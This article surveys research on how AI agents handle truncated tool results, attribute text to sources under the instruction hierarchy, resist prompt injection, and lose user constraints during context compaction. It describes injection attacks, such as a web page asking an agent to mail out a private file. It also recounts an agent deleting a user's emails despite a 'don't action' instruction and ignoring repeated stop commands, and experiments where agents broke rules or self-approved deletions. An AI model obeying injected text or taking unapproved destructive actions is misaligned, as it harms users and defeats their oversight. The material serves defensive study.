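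The researchers suggest that the cause is the transformer's attention mechanism, because a missing line has no tokens for the model to attend to. To test this, they put a marker, such as "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of underscores, wherever they had deleted something. The scores of three models rose by an average of 35.7% in relative terms, and the average score went from about 48% to about 63%.

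The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. A marker gives the model a token to attend to, but it also shows where each gap is, which would help any reader, whatever its internal mechanism. The researchers also didn't measure attention directly. Claude and Gemini scored over 95% on the number sequences when they used reasoning, so transformers can detect omissions in at least some material. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 7.9% but added about 8,000 tokens per task, more than the average length of the two documents together.

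These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and there are few later results. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studies the effect of stray spaces inside words, repeated the task with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. It describes omission detection as still "far from ceiling". GPT-5.2 did best in most settings, and reasoning helped it consistently but did not reliably help Gemini. Models still found insertions more easily than omissions, even though the inserted lines matched the style of each document, such as invented clauses in a legal contract, so this result answers the objection about Harry Potter.

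In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers that contained planted errors. Reviewers with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered only 10% to 15% of the missing entries and were six to seven times as good at catching wrong ones. With GPT-5.1 as the reviewer, the ratio fell to about 1.5. The paper attributes the smaller ratio to a greater willingness to add entries, not to a better ability to find the missing ones.

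An agent with a partial tool result has a harder task than any of these models, because it has no original to compare the result with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which studies models that check clinical notes, points out that a checker can't use markers, since anyone who could place them would already know what was missing. In that study, an automatic search for better instructions produced a different remedy. The checker goes through a list of expected items and looks for each one, so it searches for specific things instead of gaps. An agent could do the same with the failed payments, but only if it had a full list of them from another source.

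When a tool cuts its own output, the gap is much easier to report, because the tool has the gap's exact location and can mark it with almost no extra work.

### What agents do after a truncation notice

Some coding agents already receive such notices. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 published sessions in which agents fixed software. The sessions came from two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each running two open models. Of the 56,164 tool results, 518 (less than 1%) carried a notice that the harness had truncated them, but 367 of the 600 sessions contained at least one such notice.

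In 468 results, the notice explained how to get the missing part, such as by searching the file for a specific term. The agent's next action was a narrower query in 76.9% of these. The other 50 results had a marker with no advice, and the agent narrowed its query in 44.0% of them. No agent repeated the same command, and only one ended its session after a notice with advice.

The difference suggests that advice helps, but Kumar and Pandey counted what happened in existing sessions, where the two kinds of notice were not randomly assigned. Advice may have come mostly with one harness, tool or kind of output. If it tended to follow large files, for example, the agents might have narrowed their queries anyway, because searching is the obvious next step with a large file. A bare marker might have followed a test log in which the agent could already see the error it needed. An experiment to test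 the effect of advice would have to cut the same output in the same way and vary only the notice.

Kumar and Pandey note that the sessions don't show whether the agents' narrower queries found what the harness had cut. The collection also leaves out sessions that reached their step limit, so an agent that kept rereading a long log until it ran out of steps would be missing from the data, even though it would be a clear example of truncation causing a failure.

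### What a result should state

The experiments point to a fairly simple remedy. Models handled coverage far better when the text stated it outright, markers helped them find gaps, and advice went along with more useful next steps. A tool result should therefore state its total, the range it covers, what the tool left out, and how to get the rest. For the payments query, these would be:

| Part of the notice | Content | What the agent can do with it |
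|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,340 payments match | Report the right number, and see that 100 refunds don't finish the job |
| Range | Status "failed", all dates, highest payment numbers first, from the newest down to 88,140 | Answer questions about any payment from 88,140 upwards |
| Left out | 2,240 rows, and the columns for time and error code | Avoid guessing when or why the payments failed |
| How to continue | Request failures below payment 88,140, or run a summary query for counts and sums | Fetch the rest, or get a total without reading every row |

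The notice takes well under 100 tokens, and empty results need it as much as long ones do. It should repeat the search conditions because the total applies only to that query. For the search on "FDAAA 801 violations", "0 of 0 trials match" would be accurate but would still mislead the agent. If the notice also includes the search term, the agent can see that the wording may be at fault.

Counting every match can be slow in a large database, and some services don't provide a total. The tool can instead request 101 rows and pass on up to 100. If a 101st row arrives, the tool can add a notice that there are more results. Otherwise, it can add a notice that the list is complete. This lets the agent distinguish a complete list of exactly 100 rows from the first 100 of a longer list, though it doesn't give the longer list's total.

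The instructions for continuing need care, especially when the agent changes the data as it goes. Suppose the agent fetches failed payments by position, 100 at a time, and refunds each page before requesting the next. Refunded payments drop off the list, so the rest move up 100 places. When the agent asks for positions 101 to 200, it gets the payments that were originally at 201 to 300. It misses the hundred in between, and continues to skip every second hundred. After 12 pages it has refunded 1,200 payments and missed 1,140, and the next page comes back empty, as if the list had ended.

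Continuing from the last payment number instead of a position avoids this, because the refunds don't change the numbers. A total would also expose the error, since an agent is unlikely to mistake an empty page for the end of the list if the page includes the note "1,140 payments match".

A program can't report a gap it has no information about. If an API drops a field, the wrapper may pass on an accurate row count without indicating that a column is missing. Singh and colleagues propose that tools and wrappers publish their limitations in a machine-readable form, and that each layer carry those limitations forward to the final answer. This would require cooperation among database providers, wrapper developers and the companies that build agents, who often have no direct contact with one another.

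A coverage notice is also only as reliable as its source. The count of 2,340 comes from the database, but if the agent fetches a web page presented as a complete list of a company's recalled products, the claim of completeness comes from the page's author. Both reach the model as text in a tool message.

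## How a model tells who said what

Results from a company's own database and from an unknown web page carry the same role tag, so the tag doesn't indicate how much the model should rely on either.

### Source, credibility and authority

The question of who said something can be about a text's source, its credibility or its authority. The source is whoever or whatever produced the text. Credibility is how likely the content is to be true. Authority is the source's right to give the agent instructions. Credibility and authority often differ. A user has authority but may be wrong, for instance if she tells the agent that a service is down when a colleague repaired it an hour earlier. A log has no authority, but it is good evidence about errors up to its last line.

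The table applies the three properties to the payments example. Suppose the agent also wrote at 09:05 that release 41 had probably caused the errors.

| Text | Source | Credibility | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request to put things right | The user | Not applicable, since a request is neither true nor false | Yes, within the developer's limits |
| The log lines | The payment service | High, for events up to 08:58 | None |
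| The comment that finance has approved all refunds | An unknown author, through the ticket reader | Uncertain | None |
| The remark about release 41 | The model | No higher than that of the evidence behind it | None |

Anyone who can write in the ticket could have written the comment, so it doesn't give the agent permission to pay the refunds. The comment may well be true, since someone in finance may have approved the refunds and a support worker may have noted it. The agent can use it to decide where to check. If the company records approvals in a finance system, the agent can look there, and otherwise it can ask the user. Once it finds the approval, it can rely on that record instead of the comment.

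Learning that the finance director wrote the comment would make the claim much more credible, but whether she may instruct this agent would still depend on the company's rules.

An agent that misjudges whose instructions have authority is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which it obeys text from an untrusted source as if its user had written it. Even without an attacker, an honest but mistaken comment could lead to the same wrong payments.

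### The instruction hierarchy

AI developers deal with authority mainly by training models to follow the instruction hierarchy, a rule for which message to follow when messages conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) introduced it, ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. OpenAI later added developer messages, just below system messages. Training on examples of conflicting messages worked far better than stating the rule in a system message. *IHEval* (2025) likewise found that adding the order of priority to the prompt brought no noticeable improvement.

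Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's current version of the rule precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that the *i*-th role's instructions allow, counting down from the system message. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that set is not empty, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each role can narrow the range of responses that higher roles allow, but the model should disregard an instruction that would leave no acceptable response. Suppose the developer forbids single refunds above 500, and a ticket contains an instruction to ignore that limit. No response can satisfy both, so the model should disregard the instruction in the ticket.

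The ticket comment shows a gap in this rule, which ranks sources when they conflict but doesn't deny any of them authority. The comment conflicts with nothing, because the user has just asked the agent to put things right, and paying refunds is one way to do that. If the ticket told the agent to refund everyone, a model following the rule literally would comply. Many descriptions of the tool role include a stricter rule, that tool text should inform the agent and never command it. Even that rule doesn't quite cover the comment, which is phrased as a claim that someone else has given permission, not as a command. The agent has to recognise that it can't accept that claim from this source.

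The ranks are also coarse. The log and the ticket comment carry the same tool tag, though only the payment service can write to the log and many people can write in the ticket. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the hierarchy also cannot distinguish a company's own skill files, which hold instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks, from those of third parties. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, but all data and tool output still share the lowest one.

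### What training has achieved

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks that each contained a high-priority instruction, such as to answer in a certain format, and a lower-priority message that conflicted with it. A second model wrote the conflicting messages during training, so they got harder as GPT-5-Mini improved. The tasks were easy, so failures came from handling the conflict badly. A short program graded every answer. Some tasks only looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message had described as not confidential, and a model that refused anything involving passwords would fail these.

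| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who adapted their attempts | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| System message against user message | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user message | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

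These large gains extended to kinds of conflict that were not in the training data. However, people who adapted their attempts still got past the model nearly 12% of the time, which is a lot for an agent that can pay out money.

Other developers' models vary far more. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose. When given only one instruction from a pair, each model followed it at least 94% of the time. When one instruction was in the system message and the other in the user message, the models followed the system message in 10% to 96% of responses.

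The researchers also put both instructions in the user message to test whether the system tag made a difference. The tag clearly raised compliance in three models and had almost no effect in two. One of those two, Gemma-3-27B, has no separate system role in its template, so the tag could hardly have affected it. The other three models followed an instruction less often when it came from the system message, and the drop was largest in Llama-3.1-8B. The test covers only format and style, and most of its eight models are small.

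*IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that the tool tasks in *IHEval* used calls and results written in advance, so the models did not choose their own calls as an agent does.

### Probing for roles

When a model obeys the wrong message, it may have identified the source correctly but ignored the ranking, or it may have attributed the text to the wrong source. Psychologists have studied the second kind of error in people. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) summarises an account in which people infer where a memory came from by its qualities, such as how much perceptual detail it has and whether it carries traces of their own thinking. A language model has an explicit marker, the role tag, but it might still judge the source by the qualities of the text.

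Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. For each model, the researchers took 250 passages of web text and put every passage inside each of five tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. In ordinary conversations, text inside user tags also sounds like a user, so a probe could learn the style instead of the tag. Here the wording was the same under all five tags, so the probe could learn only how the tag changed the activations. The trained probe gives each token in new text a probability for each role.

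The first test of the probes used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and a short conversation about growing tomatoes. The model processed the same words with the correct tags, then with no tags, and then with user tags around the whole conversation, including the model's own reasoning and answers.

| Tags | Reasoning-style text scored as reasoning | User-style text scored as user | Assistant-style text scored as assistant |
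|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| User tags around everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

The first row shows that the probes work on real conversation, which they were never trained on. The second row is surprising because probes trained only to detect tags gave nearly the same scores when there were no tags. In the third row, the reasoning-style text scored only 2% as user text, although a model that relied on the tags would have identified it as the user's.

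Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models, because one conversation in one model is weak evidence. This time they put everything inside tool tags, as when a web page contains text that reads like a user's request. The table shows the scores for text that real users had written.

| Model | Scored as user, user tags | Scored as tool, user tags | Scored as user, tool tags | Scored as tool, tool tags |
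|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Tool tags lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the activations reflected the tags, the user score would be close to 0% and the tool score close to 100%. Tool tags had even less effect on text in the style of the model's own answers, which still scored 85% to 98% as assistant text.

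Like style, position can outweigh a tag when a model identifies system text. The further a token was from the start of the input, the less the probes scored it as system text, and adding system tags didn't change this. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why instructions near the end of a long system prompt get lower priority.

These scores also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a request to send a private file to an outside address. The request was always the same, but the text around it varied. Before the agent produced any output, the researchers measured how strongly the request scored as user text, and they grouped the trials by that score. The agent complied in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest, with an almost steady rise in between. Attacks that exploited this confusion succeeded about 60% of the time against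 six models from 2025 that resisted standard attacks almost completely.

### How much the probes show

Ye and colleagues go further than the evidence supports when they conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations.

A probe of this kind measures activations along only one direction, the one in which tags shift neutral text. User-style text apparently shifts them further in that same direction. The tag could still affect the activations in other directions, which the probe doesn't measure. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate instructions from data, using prompts designed so that simple word-level cues would not reveal which was which. In the ordinary version of the model, the two became reliably separable after several layers. The two studies used different models and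 prompts, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the *ASIDE* result suggests that some information about roles survives.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues found something comparable in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that nearly always followed the user's instruction over the system message. A probe on its activations just before it answered predicted which instruction would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction from the type and wording of the conflict alone. Pushing the activations in a suitable direction raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts, so the model could follow the system message more often than it normally did. However, the probe detects which instruction will win, not who wrote each one.

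The rise from 2% to 70% doesn't prove that role confusion causes the failures, since the text around a request might both raise its user score and make it more persuasive in some other way. Ye and colleagues tested part of this explanation and found that the score still predicted success after they controlled for the role claimed in the surrounding text. They also probed only open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest models of 2026 may behave differently.

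Models mostly don't use the role tag, but even perfect tracking of tags wouldn't show who wrote the ticket comment, because that information is missing from the context.

### More training, or a different architecture

Further training is one possible response to these findings, but Ye and colleagues are sceptical because they think models resist injections by recognising familiar attacks. A model that defends itself this way has to treat anything that resembles an attack as suspect, including real requests from its user. Guo and colleagues' results are some evidence against this. Their model improved on unfamiliar attacks, and its score on an outside test for needless refusals fell only from 91% to 90%. But these tests measure only behaviour, so they can't show whether the model tracks roles better or recognises a wider range of attacks. Running role probes before and after training, as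 Ye and colleagues propose, would help to settle this.

The design of the training data may matter as much as its amount. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) makes a training example by putting one text-processing instruction in the system message and another in the user message, then swaps them to make a second example. The swap changes the right answer but not the wording of the instructions, so a model can't learn to rank them by style or content.

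Other researchers change the model itself so that the source of each token is part of its input. In an ordinary model, a word has the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents it at the first layer) wherever it occurs. ASIDE gives it a second one when it occurs in data. The method splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that

(*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*).

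The rotation adds no parameters and leaves the length of the embedding unchanged. Zverev and colleagues then trained the altered models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

The separation test places an unrelated instruction either among the real instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case but not in the second. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over comparison models that had special tokens marking the data. The average success rate of injections fell on all four tests with untrusted documents, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one and from 45% to 36% on another, though a few individual models got worse.

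Zverev and colleagues also replaced the embeddings of an instruction hidden in the data with those of a real instruction, leaving the words unchanged. The model then carried it out almost twice as often, so in these models, at least, the internal marking of a role affects what the model obeys. All the models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and every test was a single exchange, whereas an agent's session is much longer and mixes many sources.

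A more recent design extends the marking beyond the first layer. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give each token one of four labels: operator, model, user or other trusted content, and untrusted data. Besides changing the embeddings, the labels change the scores from which the model computes its attention weights. The score between a token *i* and an earlier token *j* becomes

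*a*ᵢⱼ = (**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ) / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ),

where the first term is the usual score, computed from the content of the two tokens, and *B* depends only on their labels *r*. For a token of the model's own output and a token of untrusted data, *B* starts at a large negative number, −δ. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so this multiplies the weight by e^(−δ) before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. With δ = 5, untrusted text would keep less than 1% of its usual pull. The researchers report injection success rates close to zero on four test sets, compared with 17% to 33% for an unprotected Llama-3-8B.

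A model that pays so little attention to untrusted text may also miss the facts in it. In the training data, only the inserted instruction was labelled untrusted, while the document around it counted as trusted. A real harness can't label text this way, because it would have to find the injection first. The paper proposes labelling all outside content as untrusted by default. In the payments example, that would cover the whole ticket, including the complaint the agent has to deal with. The paper's test of general usefulness uses open-ended requests, so it doesn't show how well the model can still answer questions about an untrusted document.

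*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) puts every instruction and every piece of data in a block with its own type and identifier. The model learns to act only on an explicit call that names the instruction to carry out and the data to use, so it should be able to read a sentence inside a data block without treating it as a command.

### Can the separation be perfect?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no ordinary transformer can guarantee complete protection. Suppose an observer has to judge from an internal representation whether a text was trusted, and both cases are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

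*P* = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At 0.9, even the best observer would be wrong 5% of the time.

The formula is a standard result, so the argument depends on whether the distributions overlap. They do at the first layer, because words such as "the" have the same embedding in instructions and in data. The later layers matter more. Each representation there also reflects the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. The assumption is plausible for current models, but the theorem can't rule out a model that learns to separate instructions from data.

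They also exempt designs that enforce the separation, such as a mask that completely blocks attention from one kind of text to another, or a program outside the model that authorises tool calls. A negative bias like the one Zhang, Huang and Gu use reduces attention without blocking it, so it may not be exempt.

All these architectures depend on the application to supply correct labels. The harness can easily label a text as coming from the ticket reader, but it would need the ticket system's record of who wrote the comment to label it with its author.

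### Guesses taken for observations

An agent can also lose track of which statements are its own guesses. At 09:05 the agent wrote that release 41 had probably caused the errors, but it had seen only the log. If it reads that remark in its history at 11:30 and decides to roll back the release because the release caused the errors, it is treating a guess as a finding. The assistant tag shows that the model produced the remark, but not whether the model had read it somewhere or inferred it.

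There is little direct evidence on this error. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a task from psychology in which people distinguish words they imagined from words they saw. All the models recognised every word they had produced, which is unsurprising because the words were still in the context. They did less well on words they had been given. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 94% in one version of the test and 100% in another, while Gemma 3, with 12 billion, fell to 48% in one version, about chance. Most of these errors began when the model misread the word. Even the weakest model was right about 91% of the time on words it had read correctly.

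Models seem fairly good at saying whether a single word was theirs. An agent has the harder job of keeping a conclusion separate from the evidence for it over many steps. In the experiments on split-up tasks, models relied too much on answers they had given before they had all the facts, and the Gemini CLI agent moved files into a folder it had only assumed existed. Neither case shows that the model mistook the source of a statement, because it may have known the statement was its own and trusted it anyway.

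Storing each conclusion with the observation it rests on would help in both cases. The remark about release 41 would then be linked to log lines that contain errors but no reference to a release, so the agent, or a program checking its work, could see that the cause was unconfirmed.

### Weighing sources against each other

Once a model knows where a text came from, it has to judge how much to believe the text. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims from different kinds of source. The models consistently preferred the sources that people would presume more credible, even when they could decline to answer. But when the models were asked directly which sources they preferred, their answers differed significantly from the choices they had made. A developer therefore can't find out how an agent weighs its sources by asking it.

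Measuring the answers works better. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) has models combine estimates from four sources in a workplace chat and defines reliance on one of them as

(*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*),

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the figure from the source in question and *c* is the average of the others. If a senior manager puts customer losses at 20%, the others average 10% and the model answers 17%, its reliance on the manager is 0.7. By changing only how the manager's message is written, researchers can see whether presentation moves the number.

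Asking a model to think about its sources' credibility first may not help much. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b rated the trustworthiness of its documents before revising its answers to factual questions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

The ticket comment is harder than these cases because it names a credible source but doesn't come from one. A model that trusts the finance department might also trust any sentence that mentions it. The agent can avoid this by treating the comment as a claim about what finance decided, and checking with finance before paying anyone.

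## What is lost when a long session is summarised

The payments agent can check the refund approval with finance only while its context shows that the approval was a comment in a ticket. In a long session, the harness eventually replaces the ticket, the log and most of the other history with a summary.

### How compaction works

Compaction usually takes three steps:

1. The harness compares the length of the history with a threshold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition as ℓ(*H*) ≥ α*L*, where ℓ(*H*) is the length of the history in tokens, *L* is the model's limit and α is a fraction. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, α is usually between 0.90 and 0.95.
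2. The harness asks a model for a summary, usually the same model that is doing the task. The prompt in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, asks what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. It also asks for any constraints "that should persist".
3. The harness starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The next call sees only these, though some harnesses also keep the latest turns word for word.

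In Wang and colleagues' tests, summarising shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. Summary length barely depended on history length. On one set of sessions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 672 tokens for histories of 10,000 tokens and 857 for histories of 100,000.

### How an observation turns into a fact

Suppose the payments agent's window fills up at 11:00. The summary below is invented, but it would pass a quick reading.

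| Full history | Summary | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Log lines read at 09:00 reporting errors, the last stamped 08:58 | The payment service is failing. | The time |
| 100 rows from a query that gave no total | 100 payments have failed. | The hint that the tool stopped at a limit |
| A ticket comment that finance has approved all refunds | Finance has approved the refunds. | The source |
| The agent's remark that release 41 had probably caused the errors | Release 41 caused the errors. | The fact that this was a guess |

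Compaction removed the details in the last column, which a careful model could otherwise have used. All four sentences also now share one role tag, although they came from three tools and the model itself. A system like Concord, which repairs outdated tool results in place, no longer has a tool result to repair.

Keeping the time, source and coverage of an observation would take perhaps 30 more words. But neither OpenCode's prompt nor the two that Wang and colleagues mainly tested explicitly requires these qualifiers. It is unclear how often real summaries lose them, because the main studies of compaction count lost instructions instead.

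### An inbox deleted without permission

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. The agent ran on a computer in her home. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports from Yue's post that it deleted her whole inbox, although the agent's own figure was hundreds of emails.

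Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

Her explanation is plausible but can't account for everything. Willison also describes a screenshot in which Yue tells the agent three times in three minutes to stop, while it keeps running commands. Those messages were new, so compaction had not removed them. Yue had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files beforehand, and according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wondered whether she had missed one.

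The agent's own account doesn't show whether Yue's instruction was still in its context when it deleted her emails. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes its reply when she asked if it remembered the instruction: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But Yue had repeated the instruction in her question, so the agent could have given this answer even if the original had been lost.

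Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then sent a message such as "keep going", which never authorised a deletion. The researchers ran the agent up to the compaction 20 times and continued each run with five different phrasings of the user's message, for 100 sessions in total.

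| Situation | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction, instruction kept in the summary | 2 of 25 |
| After compaction, instruction missing from the summary | 28 of 75 |
| After compaction, with the user repeating the instruction | 13 of 100 |

The second and third rows follow from the paper's totals. They cover only 5 and 15 different summaries, each used to start five sessions, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the agent deleted emails far more often when the summary left out the instruction.

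The last row shows that the agent sometimes ignored the instruction even when it had it. These sessions started from the same summaries, but the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. In one session, the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

### Which instructions disappear

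Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, ConPact, to measure the loss more broadly. It tests side constraints, which are instructions about how to do the work that continue to apply later, such as showing the user every email before sending it. The researchers wrote 15 constraints and inserted each into 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens for each of three kinds of session: chat, tool use and online research. A model then checked whether the compacted text still contained the constraint, and its verdicts matched a person's in all 50 cases that both checked.

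On average, 17% of the constraints survived. The average includes two methods that don't write a summary and kept almost none of the constraints. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes less informative tokens. Results for GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting.

Constraints were hardest to keep in the chat histories, but these were also the least realistic. Each joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably assume that an instruction from the first no longer applied. This can't explain the whole loss, because summaries of the research histories also kept few constraints, and each of those histories was a single session. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports, along with the sessions in which coding agents had worked on those reports. No method kept more than 28.6%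 of these constraints.

Constraints survived more often in shorter histories, and about 90% survived in tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens. They also tended to survive more often if they came late in the history or the user had marked them as important. Telling the summariser to preserve every constraint helped, but the best survival rate on the chat histories was still only 37.6%.

Salle and colleagues found a much smaller loss in real coding sessions. They took 44 sessions between people and coding agents, extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and checked whether the next summary contained them. It did in 81% of cases, or about 75% according to a second judge. But the loss depended heavily on the type of constraint:

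| Type of constraint | Example | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |

Much of the gap between 17% and 81% probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Descriptions of what to build were the largest group in Salle and colleagues' sample, but Wang and colleagues' definition excludes them as part of the task. The models and harnesses also differed.

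Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue the task. An agent needs to know what a feature is to write it, but can do so without knowing that the user wanted to review each phase. The agent can also recover facts about the work by rereading its own files, while an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

### Repeated summaries

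Long sessions go through many compactions, and each new summary draws on the last. Salle and colleagues studied this process on ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message contains three rules: don't copy the existing program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. About 36% of the rules remained after ten rounds, compared with the roughly 3% that would have remained if every summary had lost rules at the rate of the first. This may be because a rule that has made it into one summary is easier to copy into the next. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

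### What agents do without the rule

A missing rule matters only if the agent would otherwise have followed it. Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay*. Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by some harmless work and then a request that the agent could hardly fulfil without breaking the rule. An ordinary program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect.

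Chen ran nine such tasks three times with each of seven models under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The table covers three of the conditions, and each model's figure for a condition is based on 27 episodes.

| Model | Broke the rule, never given it | Broke the rule, full history | Broke the rule, after compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
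| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. DeepSeek broke rules in 16 episodes after compaction and in 10 when it had never received them, but this difference could easily be chance.

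In 405 episodes with five of the models, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38% of those it had dropped. Some of these episodes contained text added to make the summary lose the rule, so the results show the effect of losing a rule, not how often summaries lose one. In an experiment with GLM-5.1, the model broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen removed it from the summary, and in none when Chen put it back.

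GLM-5.1's perfect score after compaction came mainly from its own summaries. When it continued from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. The agent mattered too, since with DeepSeek's summaries Claude broke the rule in 33% of runs and DeepSeek itself in 93%. Chen's conclusion that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure therefore goes a little too far.

Compaction raised the violation rate by about 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have learned many of those norms in training and often follow them without a reminder, whereas a company's spending limit exists only in the context.

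The 30% does not estimate how often agents break rules in everyday use, because every session ended with a request to do the forbidden thing and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The rules were also in parts of the history that the harness summarises. When Chen put them in a system message that the harness preserved, compaction caused no violations.

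### Why test scores hardly change

Compaction can remove rules without affecting an agent's score. Besides ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues tested agents on reproducing research papers and on training small language models. They varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, but its scores showed no clear change, and neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6. On reproducing research papers, however, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

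When the harness removed older reasoning before summarising, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the other two models were unaffected. These comparisons used only a few tasks, with two runs each, so they could miss modest effects.

Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The goal never changes, no user adds instructions, and the agent's work is stored in files it can reread. The score measures the finished product, so it may not reflect whether the agent followed the rules while making it.

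The study also found only weak evidence that agents broke more rules once a summary had dropped them. On ProgramBench, it checked each rule after each compaction. Agents broke 23 of 3,940 rules that were missing from the latest summary (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 that were still there (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, they broke 7 of 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, compaction can't explain most of the cheating, because 10 of the 12 runs that broke a rule did so before the first summary.

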